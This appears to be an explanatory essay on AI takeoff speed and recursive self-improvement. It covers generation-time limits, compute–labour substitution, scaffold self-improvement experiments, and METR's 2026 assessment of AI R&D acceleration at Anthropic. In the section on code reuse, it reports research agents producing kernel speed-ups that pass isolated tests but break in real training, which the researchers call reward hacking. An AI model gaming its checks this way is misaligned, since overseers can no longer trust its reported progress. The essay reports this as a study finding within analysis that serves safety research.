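
The two series are identical for nearly four years. The next five doublings take about a month and a half without the minimum and five months with it. The series without the minimum reaches infinity at month 48, while the other settles into exponential growth at one doubling a month, which multiplies capability about 4,000-fold a year. This is still 18 times as fast as a doubling every 18 months, but too slow for a thousandfold gain in a week.

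That result assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gains grow, capability can rise faster than any exponential even when every round takes a month. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. In the smooth version of the same equation, it would become infinite after one month. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out a very large jump in a single round. It would rule out a takeoff in a week if every important gain required a new model that took a month to produce.

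Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of research must take. That time varies widely with the kind of improvement. A successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and a change to a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, takes seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably improve for a while and then stall, unless the model inside it also changed.

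He expects a takeoff of this kind to have four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get much shorter, growth continues at a much faster exponential rate. Finally, the possible improvements start to run out and progress levels off. In the table, the second phase lasts until about month 47 and the third begins soon afterwards.

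A rising growth rate would not show whether capability was on course to become infinite at some date. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Ord also warns that growth slower than the most explosive models predict could still be dangerous. If AI made research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A quantity that used to double every 18 months would double about every eight weeks, leaving far less time for safety research and for governments to respond.

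## What has to be reused for improvement to skip factories and training runs?

A new chip design takes months to reach data centres in quantity, and a leading model takes about three months to train. A takeoff lasting hours or weeks would end before either was ready, so its gains would have to come from chips and models that already existed when it began.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason. A company can use a software improvement almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. But only some software improvements can be used that quickly, since a better training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. The table sorts the possibilities by what an AI project could reuse. Weights are a model's parameters.

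| What is reused | Usable within hours or days | Still has to be made or redone |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | More efficient programs, chips moved from customers to research | Any increase in the total number of chips |
| Trained weights | New tools, instructions and scaffolds, short extra training | Anything that changes how the model was originally trained |
| Code and designs | Existing libraries and circuit blocks | Integration and testing, and the manufacture of any new chip |
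| Discoveries | Copies sent to every running instance | Retesting, and often retraining, for each new model |

### Installed chips

A software-only takeoff is driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Some of its gains would come from wasting less of the hardware, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining typically uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Perfect use would therefore make the same chips about three to seven times as productive, or 1.5 to 2.7 doublings, after which no further gains of this kind would be possible.

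Better algorithms have no such obvious ceiling, but researchers need chips to find them. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and models that were never released. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that cancelling final training runs would free enough money for only 11% to 29% more of everything else. Companies could free more by diverting chips that now serve customers.

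A fast-growing workforce of AI researchers could therefore run short of chips for experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists measure such substitution with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose drivers' pay rises by 1% compared with the price of lorries. A haulage company still needs one driver for each lorry, so the ratio of lorries to drivers doesn't change and the elasticity is zero. If farm workers' pay rises by 1% compared with the price of machinery, and the farmer then uses 2% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

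The next table shows what this means for research on fixed chips. It uses the standard formula, with labour and compute weighted equally:

research effort = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1, and only labour increases.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
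|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they measured how much more computing the companies used per employee.

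Their baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour readily replaces compute. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it measures research compute by the number of such experiments that the compute could support. This gives an elasticity of about zero, which means that even a huge number of extra researchers would not speed up research without more experiments.

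The same purchases lead to different conclusions in the two models. In the baseline model, companies bought far more computing per employee because it had become cheap, as one would expect if it could replace labour. The second model uses the price of an experiment as large as the largest training runs. That price rose because the runs grew faster than the cost of each calculation fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that they had no good replacement.

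The difference largely decides whether a software-only takeoff can sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions, which can be restated using r, the returns to research effort:

- If the elasticity is above 1, growth speeds up when r is above 1, as in the standard model without a compute shortage.
- If it is exactly 1, r has to be higher. With labour and compute weighted equally, it must be above 2.
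- If it is below 1, growth speeds up indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one company in one year, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second model, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the ratio isn't constant. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, but MiniMax spent only about three and a half times as much.

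The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated that price differently. This is just below the threshold of 1, which makes a self-sustaining explosion implausible under their conditions. The table shows that research effort could still rise about 325-fold before reaching its limit, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would rule out endless acceleration but not a large burst of progress.

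Researchers could also get more information from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicted the full-scale result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve these predictions. But small tests can miss algorithms whose benefits appear mainly at large scale, such as the Transformer.

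A company could settle the question most directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests cheaper experiments, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

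### Trained weights

Developers can improve a finished model in several ways without repeating its original training. The simplest is to change its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, defines scaffold improvements as those that leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but only through a short period of extra training. Developers can also make the same model run faster, as OpenAI did with Ultrafast mode. But a new architecture or much better pretraining text usually requires a new training run.

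Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques of this kind by their compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's performance as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. These gains are worth roughly one to two years of growth in training compute at the recent pace. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

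| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Working as an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
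| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

These are rough estimates from published results, and most are lower bounds. They also apply to particular tasks, whereas extra training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Nobody knows how large the total gain would be if developers combined all the techniques. Many are already in common use, so a takeoff would need new ones.

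The compute needed to run a technique matters more in a takeoff than it did in 2023. If a technique uses 80 times as much compute per answer, the same chips can run only an eightieth as many AI researchers. That may be worthwhile if the better researchers can do work that the others can't, but it is a poor way to speed up work the others can already do.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could keep improving a scaffold. The researchers' company, Weco AI, makes a research agent that writes and tests code. Their system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrote a simpler version of this agent without changing the language model inside it. Each new version attempted a set of AI research and programming tasks on a fixed budget. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it scored higher on data that the agent couldn't see.

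AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of an agent in eight days and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. Each rewrite took about two hours on average, so this loop runs on the timescale of a fast takeoff.

The improvements didn't come faster as the agent got better. AIDE² found seven, on attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and two other complete runs produced only two and four improvements. One change only repaired a faulty scoring program, which may have inflated the final score.

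Results on tasks outside the original set are therefore better evidence. The final agent scored 18% higher than Weco's own agent on programming contests and improved a weather model about twice as much. It was only slightly better on two sets of machine-learning tasks.

The experiment also left out part of the loop, because Weco's human-built agent proposed all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues later gave this job to an improved agent and compared the two, with three runs of 50 attempts each. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent came close to its final score after about 20 attempts instead of 40, but three runs are too few to rule out luck. So a better research agent has not yet proved better at improving research agents, which accelerating growth would require.

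### Existing code and designs

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the narrowest form of recursive self-improvement as AI producing better code and designs for the next generation of AI. Its examples include search algorithms, which are useful as soon as a computer runs them, and chip designs, which a factory must first turn into chips. Reusing an old chip design saves design work but not manufacturing work.

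Chip companies avoided a design productivity gap partly by reusing ready-made circuit blocks, and the size of that gap shows how much reuse can save. Even if reuse alone had closed the whole gap, it would have added only one doubling of productivity every four and a half years. Designers still had to connect the blocks and check that they worked together.

Software is easier to copy than a circuit, but making it reusable is expensive. Brooks estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a program costs about three times as much once it has the tests and documentation that other people need. Making it work as part of a larger system also triples the cost, so a component that meets both requirements costs about nine times as much. A programmer who needs the program only once is better off writing the simple version. An AI company running thousands of copies of an AI researcher could spread the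 cost over all of them, so reuse should be worthwhile more often for AI researchers than for people.

But integration would remain a problem. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations, and then used the new kernels to train real models. They counted a failure if a kernel was faster when tested alone but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed-up. The original agent failed this way 55% of the time and the final one 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's own agent. They call these failures reward hacking, a term for raising a score without achieving its purpose, but some may be ordinary integration problems. Either way, a company that added up the speed-ups from separate tests would overestimate its progress.

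Amdahl's law limits these gains too, because making one program in a training process far more efficient doesn't speed up the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such uneven progress will produce temporary growth spurts.

AI-written code can also be hard to reuse because it is complex. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which parts of their improved agents mattered and which were useless leftovers from earlier rewrites. They expect this complexity to make the agents harder to fit into existing products.

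### Discoveries copied to every instance

When a human researcher finds a better method, colleagues have to read about it and practise it. An AI company can send a new scaffold or set of weights to every running copy of a model, so they can all benefit from one copy's discovery within hours.

Copying is less helpful for making discoveries, because identical researchers tend to have the same ideas. In the weather task, Srikanth and colleagues ran each of two improved agents three times. All six runs found the same kind of change, with nearly the same gain. The original agent and Weco's own agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs. The improved agents were much more reliable, but five of their six searches added almost nothing to what a single search had found.

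Even researchers who choose ideas at random duplicate some work. If 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 ideas without consulting one another, they will test only about 632 of the ideas. A shared list would prevent this kind of duplication, but it would not help copies that all run out of ideas at the same point.

A discovery must also carry over to the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses "operational closure" to mean the share of a potential gain that remains after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Burtsev calculates a "reproduction number" by multiplying this share by the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, then dividing by how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one round of development to the next.

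For example, suppose each unit of improvement would lead to 1.5 more units in the next round if nothing were lost. If half of each gain is lost, the next round brings 0.75 units, the one after brings 0.56, and the gains shrink toward zero. If only 20% is lost, each round brings 1.2 times as much as the one before. A company could therefore go from shrinking gains to growing ones just by getting better at testing and adopting what its AI produces, without a more capable model.

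Nobody has measured operational closure directly, and Burtsev chose the values in the paper to illustrate different possibilities. Srikanth and colleagues provide a little evidence by testing their improved scaffold on stronger models that it had not been designed for. In programming contests, the scaffold helped all three models tested. It let the cheap model used during the experiment outscore Claude Fable 5 with the original scaffold, at the same cost per run. In some machine-learning competitions, however, the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5 they were within the margin of error. A scaffold may add little when a stronger model can already do what the scaffold was built to help with.

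Gains can also spread between companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.5 at the other. Neither could sustain its growth alone, but together they produce 1.2 units for every unit in the previous round. This spread makes acceleration more likely but not much faster, because rivals need time to learn about a discovery and adapt it.

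Burtsev also shows that the delay before a gain speeds up research limits how fast improvement can go. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow during each delay by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 2, the effect can double every week only if the delay is less than a week. If each gain had to wait for a three-month training run, doubling every week would require a reproduction number above 8,000. Burtsev's fastest scenario assumes a six-month delay, and AI still takes about five months to go from broadly human-level ability to far beyond it.

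## Is AI already raising the pace of AI research?

If AI already speeds up the research that improves it, the companies that use it most should be improving their models faster than they used to. METR was able to look for this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

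METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the assessment team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

### What METR measured

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data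 about equally well. Anthropic also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the speedup look larger than it is.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

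METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

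Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. METR accepted free AI use but no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. An outside team's judgement deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than an analysis others can repeat.

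Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising for months. In April it put the effect of AI "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace. In August, as Brinsa recounts, its public risk report described a significant speed-up of less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

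### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability is improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
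2. Capability depends on effective compute. Training compute did not start growing faster, so algorithmic efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
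4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, the uplift needed is perhaps tenfold.

A tenfold labour uplift means that researchers work ten times faster, not that there are ten times as many of them. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired.

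The second step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from growing compute. If that share was *s* and overall progress is now *f* times as fast, then:

speed-up in algorithms = (*f* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at one half and *f* at 2, the result is 3, the top of Cotra's range. The next table applies the second and third steps, but not the fourth, to METR's other figures. It keeps *s* at one half and attributes the whole speed-up to AI.

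| Speed-up in capability | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the pace of progress corresponds to a labour uplift of about 3 to 25 times. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, the third step would cube the multiplier instead of squaring it, giving 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9.

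Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The agreement may be luck, since slightly different assumptions would have given an estimate of 3 or 25 instead of 10.

### Why the productivity figures disagree

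| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic test, April 2026 | 52 times | Speed of one piece of training code after an AI rewrote it |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Anthropic employees' sense of their own speed |
| Merged code, spring 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code per Anthropic contributor |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic employees' sense of their own output |
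| METR survey, early 2026 | 3 times | Technical workers' sense of their own speed |
| Same survey | 1.4–2 times | Their sense of the value of their work |
| Anthropic's index, October 2026 | 1.9 times | Growth in models' test scores |
| METR trial, early 2025 | 19% slower | Measured time to finish programming tasks |

The largest figures mostly cover the smallest parts of the work. The first row, reported by Tom's Hardware, shows a test in which Anthropic asks new models to make the same training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, but speeding up one program doesn't shorten the rest of the work.

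Lines of code cover more of the work, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has calculated what the eightfold rise implies for the pace of research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest model researchers' total output rises by the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8-fold. With the weights proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the overall pace of research would rise to only 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.8 times its previous level.

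Kwa also found that this result barely depends on how well coding can replace other work. The uplift is 2.75 if the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.91 if they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2). This is partly a coincidence, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when output rises about 7.4-fold.

*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an October 2026 Infobae article about the company's securities filing, reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In Kwa's model, a 45-fold rise could mean an uplift of anywhere from 3.7 to 12, depending on the elasticity, so the code count is now a much less informative measure of uplift than it was.

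Each line of code may also be worth less when AI helps write it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a correction of that size would bring Kwa's estimate down to about two. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram Kwa's colleagues made of how all of a project's tasks depend on one another. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though other METR researchers disagree with the analysis.

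Self-reports have a different weakness, which is that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source programmers work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial is little evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

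METR could not repeat the trial with newer tools because by 2026 too many developers preferred to work with AI for a randomized comparison to be practical, which suggests that the tools had become useful. It used surveys instead. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Their estimates of speed were higher, as METR expected, because finishing a low-value task sooner adds little value.

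Anthropic's surveys have also had problems. METR's review of the company's February risk report criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* assumes that the later fourfold figure is a true labour uplift, though its author thought this very unlikely in the spring of 2026. Cotra's estimate for October is much higher, at tenfold.

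Measuring output avoids these biases but can fail to capture its quality. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested four measures of progress by fitting eight curves to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the later part. On three measures (Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

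The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's result may therefore not apply to work that is harder to check. Several curves that bend upwards also fitted well, and Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the growth.

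After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied this finding to Anthropic in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited the change to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as the original trend. Instead, each company has sped up once. On this view, METR may have measured Anthropic's late gains from reinforcement learning.

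This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, and METR agrees that other factors mattered at first. But METR bases its 80% on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. The two explanations also imply different trends from here. A better training method would give Anthropic a steeper straight line, while a feedback loop should keep making the line steeper.

There is a faint sign of the second. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 for public models and rose to 1.9 with newer internal models, a difference well within the uncertainty.

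*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises another possibility: the model may have scored so well because it belonged to a new, larger class of models. That would be a single jump, and later progress might slow again. METR's newer data make a jump alone less likely. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

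Growth can also accelerate in a total when it doesn't in any of the parts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in the total accelerated mainly because Anthropic's share of it increased.

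### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI is speeding up research in general, public discoveries should be arriving faster too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speedup in August and found that results varied by field.

In cybersecurity, vulnerability disclosures rose sharply at some projects. The developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from six to 39 by early August. But lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly, and at cURL the AI-marked findings were more often of low severity.

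Mathematics had probably accelerated as well. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server doubled between January and July, although the count is a poor measure of their quality. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, but METR calls these solutions weak evidence of acceleration.

The third field, algorithms, matters most for a takeoff, and it showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, became only about 1.4 times faster over four yearly releases. In the public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI had contributed five improvements, which accounted for a fairly small part of the progress.

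One of METR's seven series, the best known exponent for matrix multiplication, has since dropped abruptly. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. Then OpenAI's AI system found a method with an exponent of 9/4 and proved that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI can therefore make a large jump in a field where people had almost stopped making progress. Earlier record-setting methods were not faster for matrices of a practical size, and the new one may not be either.

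METR's researchers found the lack of progress in algorithms puzzling, since AI companies often announce that their models have made company software more efficient. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Other fields may also have received more money or be better suited to AI. If secrecy is the main reason, the public record understates the acceleration in algorithms, where it would matter most for a fast takeoff.

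Naam calculated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and sees no runaway acceleration in the data so far. That is compatible with METR's findings, because research can run at twice its old pace without continuing to accelerate.

### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A time horizon of 27 hours therefore refers to how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model works.

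Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The pace has almost doubled, much as it has on Anthropic's index. But Epoch AI found a faster trend for reasoning models on this measure too, so the similar speedups do not show that AI research assistants are responsible.

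If the trend continued at 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in about nine months and a working year (2,000 hours) in under two years. METR's measurements become less certain as tasks get longer. In its January 2026 version, researchers had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

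The time horizon also leaves out much of what a research leader does. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction is more like these tasks than most programming is, and nobody can check the choice quickly enough to train a model on thousands of examples.

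### How close is this to a doubling every week?

A doubling every week is 78 times as fast as one every 18 months. METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own recent past, when it was already improving much faster than a doubling every 18 months, so comparing the two figures requires a common unit.

According to dprkay, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies that it was rising by about 15 points a year before. Past training runs suggest that each doubling of effective compute adds roughly 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. If a point on Anthropic's index represents the same gain, the company's effective compute used to double about every 15 weeks and now doubles about every eight.

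Part of that comes from extra training compute, which could not grow much during a takeoff lasting weeks. Kwa estimates that this compute triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. After subtracting those doublings, the time software alone takes to double its effect has fallen from about 29 weeks to 11.

| | Software doubles every | Compared with 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before October 2025 | 29 weeks | 2.7 times |
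| Anthropic since then | 11 weeks | 7 times |
| Needed for a doubling every week | 1 week | 78 times |
| Needed for a thousandfold gain in a week | 17 hours | 780 times |

Software progress would still have to become about 11 times faster to double every week, and about 110 times faster to improve a thousandfold in a week. These figures are rough because they treat two companies' indexes as equivalent, and using METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would change them a lot.

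The pace of software progress may have risen 2.7-fold once. If it rose that much every year, it would reach one doubling a week in about two and a half years. But METR's main analysis fits a single change of slope, in October 2025, so it doesn't show that the pace is still rising. If nostalgebraist is right, reaching weekly doublings could take much longer.

### What forecasters extrapolate

Most forecasts from late 2026 give a date for highly capable AI rather than the length of the takeoff around it. They differ largely because each starts from a different trend.

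Cotra extrapolates the acceleration. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, and faster research keeps producing better AI, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is the most direct use of METR's assessment, and it also depends most on the acceleration being a feedback loop.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, bases his forecast on the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, which had reached 26% by August. If that trend continues, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The last tasks may take longer, because they probably include the judgements that were hardest for AI in METR's tests.

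The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies more on evidence from mathematics. In April 2025 Patel asked why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery. Patel has since changed his mind, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics is an encouraging precedent, but a proof is much easier to check than a research plan.

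The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models how automated coding and research combine with compute to speed up progress. Mowshowitz considers METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of that scenario, and Cotra thinks the new evidence points to much earlier dates than the group has projected. In February 2026, before METR's assessment, Kwa published a simplified version of the group's model, which projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

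Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of research returns in computer chess, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long stressed how much past progress depended on growing compute, which extra AI researchers could not replace on their own.

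Paul Christiano's best-known forecast, from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it, so a substantial acceleration should come before an extreme one. A company whose research runs at about twice its old pace, while people still make the most important decisions, is roughly what we should expect in the early stages if that argument is right.
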